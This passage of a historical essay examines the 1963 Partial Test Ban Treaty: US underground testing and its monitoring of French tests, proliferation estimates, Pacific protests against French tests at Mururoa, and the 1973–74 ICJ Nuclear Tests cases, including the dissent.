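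American military leaders accepted the treaty on condition that testing continued. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), written as the Moscow talks began, they judged that a ban on all but underground tests would be "militarily disadvantageous" and that only overriding non-military reasons could justify it. They wanted underground tests to go on fast enough to ensure progress, and the country to stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. Underground testing would also keep the weapons laboratories busy and stop their best scientists from leaving.

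The Chiefs' opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. Burr and Montford write that the Chiefs approved it once the White House met their conditions on testing and on better monitoring of other countries. In the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a senator reassures colleagues that the government intended to maintain American superiority through "intensive underground testing programs". The Chiefs were still relying on this bargain in 1977, when they called for an "aggressive" underground programme in keeping with the treaty's safeguards, according to a document released by the Department of Defense.

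Defense officials then used the programme to argue against a complete ban. According to *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010), the Pentagon resisted one under President Johnson because it would have hindered new strategic weapons, such as missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the United States had lost its superiority in strategic missiles and that only its weapon designers and underground tests had held back the loss of its technological lead. A year later John S. Foster, the Pentagon's research director, argued for continued testing because he wanted new low-yield weapons and worried that trained staff would lose interest without it.

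In early 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a comprehensive test ban, but President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, rejected it. The two governments settled for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it until 1990.

Burr and Montford conclude that the 1963 treaty "facilitated" superpower weapons development by making underground tests routine. This slightly overstates the treaty's role, since the United States had already carried out 57 underground tests in 1962, and both superpowers would have kept testing in some form without a treaty. The treaty's main effect was political. It removed the fallout that had turned the public against testing, which left the governments under less pressure to negotiate a complete ban.

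### What the ban made harder

The Joint Chiefs listed the work that the United States would have to give up under the treaty. It could no longer test weapons of 10 to 100 megatons, and it would lose most tests of what an explosion does to its surroundings. The Chiefs wanted to know whether an explosion's electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics, would disable missiles in their silos. They also needed tests to design missile defences and to check that American warheads could get through Soviet defences. Troops could no longer train with real tactical nuclear weapons.

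The Joint Chiefs thought the Soviet Union would lose less from the ban, because it had probably already learned things from its large tests about high yields and pulse effects that the Americans didn't know. They expected the ban to preserve a Soviet lead in very large weapons.

No country has exploded a device of ten megatons or more since the treaty. The ban was one cause, because such an explosion is hard to contain underground. But the superpowers also had little demand for such large weapons, since both were moving towards missiles with several smaller warheads.

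Below that size, the ban mostly added expense. The Chiefs had warned that designers would struggle to improve weapons of up to ten megatons unless the government found somewhere to explode megaton devices underground. The government found a site on Amchitka, an island off Alaska, and on 6 November 1971 it exploded a device of just under five megatons there, its largest underground test. The test, called Cannikin, was a trial of the warhead for Spartan, a missile meant to shoot down other missiles. The Chiefs had also warned that the ban would obstruct missile defence. Engineers could still test the warhead under the treaty, but they could not find out how its explosion would affect radar in the open air.

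### NICE DOG

France was still testing in the open air, and the Pentagon used French explosions to fill some of this gap. US intelligence had monitored French tests from the start, first in North Africa and then in the Pacific, to track France's capabilities. According to the National Security Archive, documents show that by the early 1970s the United States was also using the tests to collect data on weapons effects for its own programmes and to calibrate its detection equipment.

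In March 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, sent Kissinger, then national security adviser, a plan, code-named NICE DOG/DIAL FLOWER, to observe that year's French test series. Laird argued that this would comply with the treaty because the Americans would work "independently" of France. State Department officials thought such close monitoring could count as taking part in a banned explosion, which Article I forbids, but Kissinger overruled them.

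The argument resumed in 1973, when Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed an addition called HULA HOOP. Helicopters would take part in an experiment to send radar signals through the mushroom cloud and collect data for the American missile defence programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau wanted a more discreet approach, but William Porter, a senior department official, overruled it. The White House committee that authorised intelligence operations approved the flights and told the Pentagon to tell the French about the helicopters to avoid a collision.

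Laird's legal argument was reasonable in 1972, because France was going to test whether or not anyone watched. It was weaker in 1973, when the Pentagon was to notify the French about its flights so that both could use the airspace around a test that the treaty prohibited. This coordination still fell far short of helping France build or explode a bomb.

Through the programme, the United States gained military value from the kind of explosion it had promised not to encourage. From 1969 the Nixon administration also avoided criticising French tests, though the documents attribute this to its wish for better relations with Paris and do not mention the data. Whatever the motive, the United States had less reason to press France to stop testing while it benefited from the tests.

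### How many countries got the bomb

In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In the same answer, he spoke of a president facing as many as 25 in the 1970s. By the end of 1970, five countries had tested a nuclear weapon. India carried out a nuclear explosion in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, bringing the total to seven. Most analysts also count Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, as a nuclear state from the late 1960s.

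The treaty cannot explain the whole difference, because Kennedy's figures were far higher than his own officials' estimates. In July 1962 McNamara told him that up to 16 countries would have the resources to make and deliver nuclear weapons within ten years, but that only a few would do so. McNamara named China and Israel as likely, and India, Sweden and perhaps South Africa as possible. In February 1963, a month before the press conference, he lowered his estimate of the number of capable countries to eight.

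The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (28 June 1963) also counted eight countries, not including France. It found that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try to produce a weapon unless outside pressure deterred it. India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany had kept to peaceful work. The analysts thought political and military aims mattered more than money or skill, since a minimal programme of one or two small weapons a year would cost only $140–180 million up to the first explosion.

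The analysts finished this estimate before the Moscow talks began, so the treaty did not cause the low number of countries seeking weapons. The CIA's later *Prospects for a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Over the Next Decade* (1964), finished a few days after China's first test, named India as the only new country likely to build nuclear weapons. That forecast was close to what happened.

### Testing underground for the first time

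A test ban slows the spread of weapons only if countries need tests and cannot easily carry them out in a way the ban permits. In his 1962 paper, McNamara accepted that countries needed tests, since they could build an untested bomb but could not be sure of it unless another nuclear power supplied a detailed design. On the second condition, he expected an atmospheric ban to have a "more limited" effect than a complete one, and to do nothing to make testing itself unacceptable.

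American intelligence assessments differed on how hard it was to test underground. The June 1963 estimate said underground testing could work in some cases but would cost more, take much longer and produce less useful measurements. In April 1964, an intelligence committee thought that neither cost, geology nor the measuring instruments would stop a newcomer. Public information about American weapons could help a country choose a design. It would probably pick a small implosion device, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear core until it detonates. The committee thought one test was essential and had a high chance of succeeding.

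Both findings can be right, because they apply to different kinds of programme. A country that wanted warheads for advanced missiles would need a series of tests and good measurements, so testing underground would slow it down. One small explosion would be enough for a country that wanted to show it could build a simple bomb. The treaty therefore did little to hinder the most likely newcomers.

### India's test

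India joined the treaty in 1963. In May 1974 it exploded its first nuclear device underground in the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The treaty allowed any underground explosion, peaceful or not, if the debris stayed inside India. The test closely matched what the 1964 committee had described. India did not test again until 1998.

India tested a nuclear device eleven years after signing the treaty, although the CIA had estimated in 1963 that India would need only four or five years once it decided to build one. This does not show that the treaty caused the delay, because the CIA attributed India's restraint to strong psychological and political barriers at home, and doubted that a Chinese test alone would overcome them.

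The treaty probably influenced India's decision to test underground. India and Pakistan, both signatories, have tested only underground. North Korea never signed, and all six of its tests were underground too, so the treaty can't be the only reason countries test this way. A country testing in secret or close to its neighbours has other reasons to avoid testing in the atmosphere.

A complete ban might have done more to slow the spread of weapons. In 1965 officials at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that it would add significantly to the pressures against proliferation, though it could give no "iron-clad assurance". They expected both India and Israel to sign. The agency was arguing for its own policy, but India was at least a plausible signatory then. When a comprehensive treaty was ready in 1996, India refused to sign it.

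### Whether the test ban led to the NPT

Supporters of the 1963 treaty often say that it prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which all parties except five recognised nuclear powers gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. The two treaties have some clear links. Harriman discussed the spread of nuclear weapons with Soviet leaders during the Moscow talks, and a resolution before the U.S. Senate in 1973 noted that both treaties committed the United States to seek a comprehensive test ban. The 1963 treaty also showed that Washington and Moscow could write an arms agreement together and get most other countries to sign it.

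These links do not show that the test ban led to the non-proliferation treaty. According to the National Security Archive, the Johnson administration worked on non-proliferation directly instead of pursuing a wider test ban. A major obstacle to a non-proliferation agreement was the planned NATO nuclear force, which Moscow saw as a route to West German nuclear weapons. Washington removed that obstacle by giving up the plan, not through the test ban.

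The countries that mattered most also provide little support for the claim that the treaty slowed the spread of weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan signed the test ban in 1963 but have never joined the NPT, while France and China refused the test ban but joined the NPT in 1992. The 1963 treaty may have made it easier for the superpowers to work together on the NPT, but signing it did not lead India, Israel or Pakistan to give up the option of building a bomb.

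## Protest and diplomacy in the Pacific against French tests

France had never joined the treaty, so the countries downwind of Mururoa could not use it to stop French tests. Between 1963 and 1974 they tried diplomatic notes, United Nations resolutions, boycotts, protest boats, warships and a lawsuit. New Zealand was the most persistent, and its correspondence with the French government appears in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Cases* (1978).

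### Notes and monitoring stations

New Zealand enquired informally in Paris after press reports of the French plans in January 1963, and on 14 March it sent a formal note asking what France intended. It also passed on the concerns of Western Samoa. In early May General Thiry told reporters in Papeete, the capital of French Polynesia, that there would be a test zone around Mururoa. New Zealand protested on 22 May. The southern Cook Islands, which were then New Zealand territory, lay about 1,000 nautical miles from the atoll.

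The French Foreign Ministry replied with its usual argument about disarmament and added that other states had already tested in the Pacific. In September the French embassy complained of a systematic campaign against France and pointed out that New Zealand had not objected when Kennedy said he would keep Johnston Island ready for tests. New Zealand answered that Kennedy was preparing in case the treaty broke down, while France intended to test regardless. It added that it had discouraged calls for economic retaliation and did not favour direct action by sections of the public.

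The French complaint had some substance. Norman Kirk, who became prime minister in late 1972, conceded that New Zealand had largely failed to oppose earlier American and British tests in the Pacific. But New Zealand had voted at the United Nations in 1962 to condemn all nuclear tests, a year before it learned that France planned to test in Polynesia.

Australia was more cautious. In September 1964 its external affairs minister, Paul Hasluck, said it had not backed a New Zealand protest in the UN General Assembly because too few governments would have joined in for the protest to mean much, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Aust. Failure To Support N.Z*. The historian Stewart Firth, quoted in *Pacific Fall-Out*, a student exhibition from Hist Archival Projects, calls Australia's protests in these years "timid and respectful diplomatic notes".

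New Zealand took its first practical step in April 1966, when it barred French military aircraft and ships from visiting its territory, and the aircraft from flying over it, unless France gave an assurance that they were not carrying material for the tests or for the personnel running them. It cited its obligations under the 1963 treaty. France had just asked to fly a military DC-8 over Niue and the Cook Islands on its way from New Caledonia to Hao, an atoll in French Polynesia. France withdrew the request rather than give the assurance, and routed the plane around the islands. New Zealand read the treaty's ban on "in any way participating" in a test more strictly than the United States did when it sent aircraft to collect data from French explosions.

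New Zealand also set up monitoring stations on several Pacific islands. These recorded high levels of radioactivity in the air and rain of the Cook Islands, Western Samoa and Fiji after the French tests of 11 September and 4 October 1966. French officials agreed that the levels had risen temporarily, but quoted G. E. Roth, the director of New Zealand's National Radiation Laboratory, as accepting that there was no health risk, because the permitted dose assumed a year's intake and the increase had lasted only days. Roth had said this on 28 September, before the October test.

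The monitoring showed that French debris was reaching the islands, but it also gave France evidence that the doses were small. In February 1973 the French ambassador cited the laboratory's reports to argue that the tests had never endangered New Zealanders. Kirk argued that any added radiation carried some risk, and that the people exposed had neither chosen it nor gained anything from it. He did not claim that the tests had made anyone ill, and his argument was stronger because it did not depend on the size of the dose.

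### The South Pacific Forum, Stockholm and the United Nations

The South Pacific Forum, a body of the region's governments, held its first meeting in Wellington in August 1971. On 5 August New Zealand's embassy in Paris delivered the Forum's appeal for France to make the test series then under way its last in the Pacific. France exploded two more devices that month and began another series in June 1972.

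Latin American governments also objected. Scientists from Chile, Peru, Ecuador, Colombia and Bolivia met French colleagues at Guayaquil, Ecuador, on 12 and 13 June 1972. According to the French ambassador, they found that contamination in their countries was not significant. As in New Zealand, political opposition continued despite the reassuring measurements. Nine days after the meeting, the five countries' foreign ministers made a statement on the tests, and New Zealand cited it as evidence of regional opposition in its *Request for the Indication of Interim Measures of Protection* (1973) to the International Court of Justice.

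The United Nations conference on the human environment opened in Stockholm on 5 June 1972, and New Zealand asked France to delay that year's tests until it was over. The first test came on 25 June, nine days after the conference closed. The two previous series had started in May or early June, so France may have waited, though bad weather or technical problems could also explain the date. Delegates at Stockholm condemned nuclear tests, especially atmospheric ones, and called on governments planning such tests to abandon them. They also adopted the principle Kirk later used, that any exposure to radiation needs to bring a benefit people could not otherwise get.

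In December 1971 the General Assembly urged every state outside the 1963 treaty to join it, and to stop testing in the atmosphere in the meantime. In November 1972 it passed another resolution against testing. Kirk told the French ambassador that this was the first time countries from different parts of the Pacific had acted together on a political question. Eight years earlier Australia had thought such a coalition impossible.

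Assembly resolutions could not compel France, however. A UN committee on the seabed failed to adopt a statement on the Pacific tests in 1971 and 1972 because its decisions had to be unanimous. In February 1974, Robert Horrocks, a journalist in Washington, wrote in *Tests pose diplomatic problem for NZ* that another resolution would probably get at least as much support as the last two. But diplomatic analysts doubted that New Zealand and its partners could achieve much more through resolutions.

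### Boycotts

Some trade unions acted without waiting for their governments. By June 1972 New Zealand's Federation of Labour had banned its members from handling goods and ships bound for French territory in the Pacific. The government, which had told France in 1963 that it disliked such action, reported the ban to Paris and, at the federation's request, agreed to ask France and the Pacific countries whether they would discuss the tests.

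Many Australians stopped buying French wine and mustard, and the postal union interrupted mail to and from France and its Pacific territories. The Strategist, an Australian policy website, reports that Prime Minister Gough Whitlam dismissed the postal ban as "maverick action". Whitlam opposed the tests more firmly than his predecessors had, but wanted the government to control the dispute. There is little evidence of what the boycotts cost France.

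Trade also gave France leverage. New Zealand depended on selling farm produce to Britain, which was joining the European Economic Community, so it needed the goodwill of the Community's members, including France. In their letters of 1972 and 1973, the French and New Zealand governments mentioned New Zealand's place in the enlarged Community market, and Kirk called the tests the one serious disagreement in a good relationship.

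### McTaggart's voyages

France declared large danger zones around Mururoa during each test series, mostly on the high seas. The zone for aircraft covered about 1.13 million square nautical miles in 1970 and 1971. New Zealand argued that no state could close international waters in this way, though it admitted that the zones had not yet affected regular commercial shipping.

In 1972 David McTaggart, a Canadian businessman living in New Zealand, sailed his yacht, the Vega, to Mururoa for Greenpeace, then a small group in Vancouver. He renamed the yacht Greenpeace III. Three other boats, the Tamure, the Boy Roel and the Magic Isle, joined the protest, according to Greenpeace's *Nuclear Campaign*. McTaggart planned to stay where the fallout would reach him, so that France could not explode a bomb without endangering his crew.

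In mid-July the yacht's crew returned to Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, after thirty days in the test area and said that a French warship had rammed them. The New Zealand Press Association's *Plan to sue French Govt* reported that they were short of money even for food. Boating New Zealand identifies the ship as the minesweeper La Paimpolaise, acting on the orders of Admiral Christian Claverie, and reports that the yacht was in international waters at the time.

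Greenpeace claims in *France Ends Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* that the yacht forced France to halt a test. The yacht may have caused a delay, but France exploded devices on 25 and 30 June, and the date of the crew's return suggests that the yacht was still in the area on at least the first of those days.

McTaggart went back in 1973 with a larger flotilla. French sailors boarded his yacht, beat him and removed the boat. France denied the attack, but a crew member had photographed it, and the pictures gave Greenpeace far more attention for its protest against the tests. In April 1975 McTaggart took the French government to court in Paris over both incidents, on charges that included piracy. According to EBSCO's *French Agents Sink the Rainbow Warrior*, he won damages.

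### The frigates

Kirk's Labour Party had promised during the 1972 election campaign to send a frigate to Mururoa with a cabinet minister aboard. Once in office, he tried negotiation first. His deputy, Hugh Watt, went to Paris in April 1973 and met President Georges Pompidou, the foreign and defence ministers and the head of the atomic energy commission. Watt wanted an assurance that the atmospheric tests were over but did not get one. On 2 May France said that it did not intend to cancel or change its programme, and a week later New Zealand took the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

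When France ignored the court's interim ruling against the tests, Kirk sent the frigate HMNZS Otago, which left Auckland on 28 June with a crew of 242. Kirk picked the minister who would sail with it, Fraser Colman, by drawing his name from a hat, according to NZHistory's *HMNZS Otago departs for Mururoa to oppose French nuclear tests*. Twenty-two sailors chose not to go. The Navy Museum explains that the navy would have preferred to send HMNZS Canterbury, its only frigate that could operate in a nuclear environment, but it was not available until July. Australia provided a tanker, HMAS Supply.

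The frigates stayed in international waters outside the test area and did not try to prevent the explosions. Kirk described the Otago as "a silent accusing witness", according to The Listener, a New Zealand magazine. The ship carried journalists and a television camera, and its crew saw the first test of 1973. Colman then moved to the Canterbury, which arrived on 25 July, and saw the second test from there.

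The New Zealand government refused to let the Otago act as a mothership for the private protest boats, because the French might have asked it to remove them, and that would have brought bad publicity. French commandos towed away yachts such as the Fri before the first test but left the frigates to watch, as a warship with a minister aboard was much harder to seize.

According to NZHistory, opposition leader Jack Marshall called the mission a "futile and empty gesture" that would only inflame the dispute. It did not stop the 1973 tests, but Kirk was seeking publicity. In August he argued that the world would not have known about the tests if it had relied on reports from the United States and the Soviet Union, as reported in the Harvard Crimson's *New Zealand Leader Opposes Future French Nuclear Tests*.

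### Opposition inside French Polynesia

The people of French Polynesia lived closest to the explosions and had the fewest official ways to object. French Polynesia was French territory, so it had no government that could send a diplomatic protest or bring a case at The Hague. The Cook Islands assembly, by contrast, passed a unanimous motion against the tests in October 1965, and New Zealand forwarded it to France.

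Some islanders protested. The Ministry for Culture and Heritage's *50 years New Zealand Government's Pacific nuclear protest* (2023) lists Tahiti among the places from which protest vessels sailed before the Otago.

In his letter of February 1973, the French ambassador presented the small local population as an advantage of the site. He wrote that the test atolls were uninhabited and that France had built shelters for the few dozen people on Tureia. He did not say whether anyone had asked for their consent. Kirk told Pompidou in May that the tests went against the wishes of the people living in the South Pacific and took place without their consent.

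### Why Washington stayed silent

After China's first test in 1964, the United States called on it to sign the treaty, but from 1969 Washington avoided criticising France. President Nixon wanted better relations with Paris and had begun secretly helping the French nuclear programme, which made it hard to condemn French tests in public. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* suggests that he kept the help secret partly because other allies might have wanted the same.

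A partial exception came in June 1972, when the United States joined Australia and New Zealand in a communiqué of ANZUS, the three countries' defence alliance. New Zealand later cited the communiqué as evidence of regional concern. But Kirk was still asking for American support in August 1973 and admitted that he was discouraged.

Washington's silence on the French tests hurt relations with Australia and New Zealand and exposed it to criticism for not upholding the atmospheric ban, according to documents released by the National Security Archive. It also increased pressure for a complete test ban, which the Pentagon opposed. In June 1974, when France said its current atmospheric series would be the last, American officials disagreed over how to respond. The US disarmament agency wanted to welcome the decision publicly, and one office proposed merely "noting" it. The State Department's European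 bureau and the National Security Council preferred to say nothing, in case a statement sounded like criticism of the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. They appear to have prevailed.

It is hard to say how long the damage lasted. The Listener describes the Otago's voyage as the start of a Labour campaign that led, more than a decade later, to New Zealand's anti-nuclear law and the loss of its status as an American ally. American silence in 1973 may have strengthened that campaign, but the later dispute was over New Zealand's own law.

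Britain was also slow to protest. In May 1973 its foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, told MPs that Australia and New Zealand were independent countries and that Britain did not speak for them, according to Hansard (1973). A year later a new British government did protest, and the French prime minister condemned it for doing so.

### Why China faced less pressure

Several countries in the region, including some that were objecting to the French tests, also protested when China exploded a 2.4-megaton hydrogen bomb on 27 June 1973, the day before the Otago sailed. But no one organised a campaign against China comparable to the boycotts, protest voyages and court action against France.

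Protests focused more on France than on China partly because of geography. Lop Nur is deep inside China, so protesters could not sail there as they could to Mururoa. French tests also caused most of the new fallout in the southern hemisphere, and the governments there organised the campaign.

The Pacific countries also resented France for testing far from its own population. Kirk listed this among the causes of public anger. The complaint did not apply to China, which was testing on its own mainland.

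France was also easier to pressure. It was a Western trading partner with a free press, and its courts could hear a protester's claim against its navy. China was much less exposed to such pressure. When the United States wanted China to avoid high-altitude tests during its Skylab space flights in 1973, it had to pass the request through the Chinese embassy in Paris.

### How France adjusted

France made some changes before 1974. From 1965 its scientists discussed safety with New Zealand, and the two countries exchanged fallout measurements. France also sent yearly data to UNSCEAR and invited a New Zealand scientist to visit the test centre. These steps addressed complaints about safety and secrecy but did not limit the testing.

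France also became more secretive. It had notified foreign missions before each test series until 1972, when it stopped. Kirk complained that it had also concealed the dates of individual explosions, which further angered people in the region. In March 1973 the State Department reported that France was changing how it announced tests in order to reduce protests. New Zealand expected only a few days' warning of the next series.

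The State Department also reported that France planned three or four low-yield atmospheric tests for 1973. This was a reduction in yield, since France had exploded megaton devices in 1968, 1970 and 1971. Protest may have contributed, but France might also have needed fewer large tests after trying out its thermonuclear designs. Yields did not stay very low, and a test in September 1974 reached 332 kilotons.

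French officials were also studying underground tests in 1973. The French ambassador in Peru put the extra cost at just over a million dollars, while the State Department estimated 15 to 20 million. Moving underground would meet the main demand of the Pacific governments without ending the French programme. In February 1975, after France announced the move, New Zealand was expected to express only "regret" about any new underground tests, as it did about American and Soviet ones, according to Papers Past's *No Protest*.

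## The Nuclear Tests cases at the International Court of Justice

On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. The 1963 treaty did not bind France, so they had to find another rule that did. They also had to show that France had agreed to let the court judge the matter.

### Why the treaty did not bind France

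Under the rule that protected France, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties put this rule in writing in 1969.

Customary international law is the main way a rule can bind states that have not joined a treaty. It consists of rules that arise from general practice accepted as law. A treaty rule can become custom if states outside the treaty also follow it because they believe the law requires them to.

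In its 1969 judgment on a dispute over the North Sea seabed, the court had set out the conditions under which a treaty rule could come to bind states outside the treaty. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to hold West Germany to a method of drawing boundaries from a convention that it had signed but not ratified. The court held that a rule had to be general enough to serve as law for everyone, and that states, including those whose interests it particularly affected, had to follow it almost uniformly and out of a sense of legal duty. The judges found that the boundary rule did not meet these conditions.

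The test ban met some of the requirements of customary international law. Most countries had joined, and no party had tested in the atmosphere since 1963. But the ban mainly affected the few states able to test, and two of the five nuclear powers were still testing in the open air. The treaty's withdrawal clause also suggested that its parties expected to be free to test again if they left. A state that objects openly while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it, and France had objected since July 1963.

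The court needed France's consent to hear the case. A state can consent by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the court, or by agreeing to a particular case. It can also make a declaration under the "optional clause" of the court's Statute, accepting in advance that other states that have made one may sue it. States may attach exceptions to these declarations. On 20 May 1966, six weeks before its first test in the Pacific, France made a declaration that excluded "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence".

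### What Australia and New Zealand claimed

To get round the defence exception, both governments relied mainly on the 1928 General Act for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes. Article 17 sent legal disputes between the Act's parties to the court of the League of Nations, and the present court's Statute gives it jurisdiction under such clauses. Australia and France had both joined the Act on 21 May 1931, and France had not excluded defence matters when it joined.

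France answered in a letter of 16 May 1973, which the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1973) summarises. France argued that the General Act had belonged to the League system and had fallen out of use when the League ended, and that even if the Act had survived, the 1966 declaration was a newer and clearer statement of what France accepted. New Zealand replied that the Act was still in force when both countries accepted the court's Statute in October 1945, and that France had acknowledged this more than once since 1946.

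The two governments relied on the French declaration itself as a second basis. Australia argued that developing nuclear weapons might not fall under the declaration's exception for national defence, an implausible claim about a programme whose stated purpose was deterrence. It also argued that if France alone could decide what counted as defence, the exception was invalid and the rest of the declaration still bound France.

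New Zealand's claims, set out in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)* (1973), were broader than Australia's, and the differences between the two applications became important later.

| | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it challenged | Atmospheric weapon tests in the South Pacific | Any nuclear tests in the South Pacific that cause fallout |
| What it asked for | A declaration that further tests would be unlawful, and an order to stop them | A declaration that the tests violated its rights |
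| Territory it wanted to protect | Australia | New Zealand, the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau |
| Harm it mentioned | Loss of control over whether its people were exposed to radiation | Contamination of the environment, and the "apprehension, anxiety and concern" of its people |

Australia and New Zealand argued most broadly that every state had a right to be free of atmospheric nuclear tests. This claim depended on the ban having become customary international law. They also argued that France violated their sovereignty by depositing radioactive material on their territory without their consent, and that the French danger zones and the fallout at sea interfered with the freedom of the high seas.

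The territorial claim did not depend on the test ban, but it had its own weakness. In a 1941 arbitration over a Canadian smelter, the arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes that had damaged farms in the United States, but said that the injury had to be serious and the evidence clear. France had told Australia in February 1973 that its tests broke no rule because nobody had shown any damage, and it cited Australia's own radiation advisers, who had found no danger to health. Australia and New Zealand therefore needed the court to accept that unwanted fallout was unlawful even when the dose was small. Such a ruling would also have cast doubt on the legality of past tests by their American and British allies.

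### The interim order and the French boycott

France refused to take part. It appointed no representative, filed no pleadings and asked the court to strike out the case. The court can continue without an absent state, and in late May it heard the two governments on their requests for interim measures.

Interim measures protect each side's rights until the judges decide a case. The judges needed to find only that the agreements the applicants cited appeared at first sight to give the court jurisdiction, and they found this. They also found that the scientific evidence did not rule out irreparable damage from fallout, although they did not say that any had occurred.

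On 22 June 1973, the court ruled by 8 votes to 6 that France "should avoid" nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory, and by the same margin it made a similar order for New Zealand and its associated islands. Both governments had asked for more. Australia wanted all atmospheric tests to stop until the judgment, and New Zealand wanted an end to any test that caused fallout. The judges protected only the territorial claim, not the asserted general right to a world without such tests. France probably could not have obeyed the orders while testing in the atmosphere, because monitoring stations had detected debris from its tests across the South Pacific.

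France tested again in July. According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), Australia reported two further series of tests, in 1973 and 1974, and told the judges that France had committed "a clear and deliberate breach" of the court's interim order. The order's legal force was unclear until 2001, when the court held, in a case between Germany and the United States, that its interim measures bind the parties. France denied that the court had any authority in the dispute, so a firmer order would probably not have changed its behaviour.

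On 2 January 1974 France withdrew from the General Act. It also ended its acceptance of the optional clause. Neither step ended the two pending cases, because the court determines its jurisdiction as of the date a case is filed.

### How the court ended the cases

The judges had told the two governments to argue first about jurisdiction and whether the claims were admissible, which they did at hearings in July 1974. On 20 December the court found, by 9 votes to 6, that the claims "no longer had any object" because France had promised to stop atmospheric testing, so it decided neither question.

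In the Australian judgment, the International Court of Justice (1974) began by considering what Australia wanted, and concluded that it wanted the tests to end and sought a declaration of illegality only as a means to that end. The judges cited Australia's own statements, including its attorney-general's statement to them in July that Australia would welcome a French assurance that there would be no more atmospheric tests, but had not received one.

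The judges then examined a series of French statements from 1974:

- On 8 June the president's office said France would be able to move to underground explosions once that summer's tests were over.
- On 10 June the French embassy told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last.
- On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference that he had made clear this round of atmospheric tests would be the last.
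- On 16 August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to make the 1974 tests the last in the atmosphere.
- On 25 September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to continue underground the following year.
- On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When a questioner noted that he had not added "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

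The judges held that a public statement by one state can legally bind it if the state intends to be bound. The statement can be spoken or written, and other states do not have to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. The judges based this on good faith, the same principle that makes treaties binding, since other states may rely on what a government publicly promises. They gave the most weight to the president's words, because a head of state speaks for his country in foreign relations. They concluded that France had made a commitment to the whole international community and could not reconsider it at will.

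Once France had a duty to stop its atmospheric tests, the judges saw no dispute left to settle. Australia had not claimed damages, and the judges thought that continuing a pointless case would harm relations between the states. They applied the same reasoning in the New Zealand case.

It is doubtful that France intended to bind itself. The judges said that they should interpret statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom, but they interpreted the French ones broadly. Most of the French statements described what France was ready or able to do. Only the president said without qualification that the tests would be the last, and he was telling reporters what he had told his ministers. France had refused to appear before the court and insisted that its tests were legal. Australia's attorney-general said in September that the foreign minister's statement was a step in the right direction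 but left France free to test again.

The court was later more cautious about such promises. In 1986 a panel of its judges ruled on a border dispute between Mali and Burkina Faso. Mali's president had told a news agency that he would accept a commission's boundary wherever it ran. The judges held that this statement did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement. They noted that France had been addressing the world at large and did not have that option.

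### The dissent

Six judges voted against each judgment. Charles Onyeama, Hardy Dillard, Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga and Humphrey Waldock dissented together in the Australian case. Their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (1974) argued that the majority had rewritten Australia's claim. Australia had called the declaration of illegality the "main prayer" of its application, and had said it would drop its request for an order if France agreed to stop because of that declaration.

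The dissenting judges' most practical objection was about timing. Australia had challenged all "further" tests from 9 May 1973, and France had carried out twelve since then. A promise about 1975 and later did not settle whether those twelve were lawful. Australia had said only that it was not seeking damages "at the present time", so a declaration from the Court that the tests were unlawful could have supported a later claim. This objection is hard to answer, because even if France kept its promise, the two governments still disagreed about tests that had already taken place.

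The dissenters also thought the procedure was unfair. The court had told Australia to argue about jurisdiction and admissibility, then decided the case on a question that neither government had argued. The majority replied that Australia had raised the June statement and commented publicly on a later one, so new hearings would serve no purpose. But Australia had commented on whether it could trust the French statements, not on whether they should end the case.

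The dissenters thought the majority had contradicted itself. It claimed an "inherent" power to deal with preliminary questions before deciding on the court's jurisdiction, but used that power to impose a permanent legal duty on France, which had never agreed to be judged. The dissenters would have settled jurisdiction first, and they thought the General Act provided it. They added that if the court could find that France had a duty to stop testing, it could also have declared any further test unlawful.

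Australia could not file the same case again, as it might have after an ordinary dismissal, because France had left the agreements that gave the court its jurisdiction.

### Whether atmospheric testing was unlawful

Critics of the judgments say the court avoided the main question. It never decided whether custom forbade atmospheric tests or whether fallout violated another country's sovereignty. A ruling for Australia would formally have bound only France and Australia, but other governments could have cited it against China, which was still testing.

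The separate opinions show that a ruling could also have gone against Australia. Judge Isaac Forster of Senegal voted with the majority but thought Australia's claim had never had an object. He described the move underground as simply "a technical step forward". Judge André Gros of France, who also voted with the majority, argued there had never been a legal dispute.

Gros had found a serious weakness in the Australian case. In its notes to France between 1963 and 1972, Australia had expressed regret and deep concern about the tests but had never called them illegal. From 1970 it had written that it would like to see the 1963 treaty "universally applied and accepted", which suggests it did not think the ban already applied to everyone. Australia first called the tests illegal on 3 January 1973, soon after Labor had won an election on an anti-nuclear platform. Gros thought that a change of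 government could not make them unlawful.

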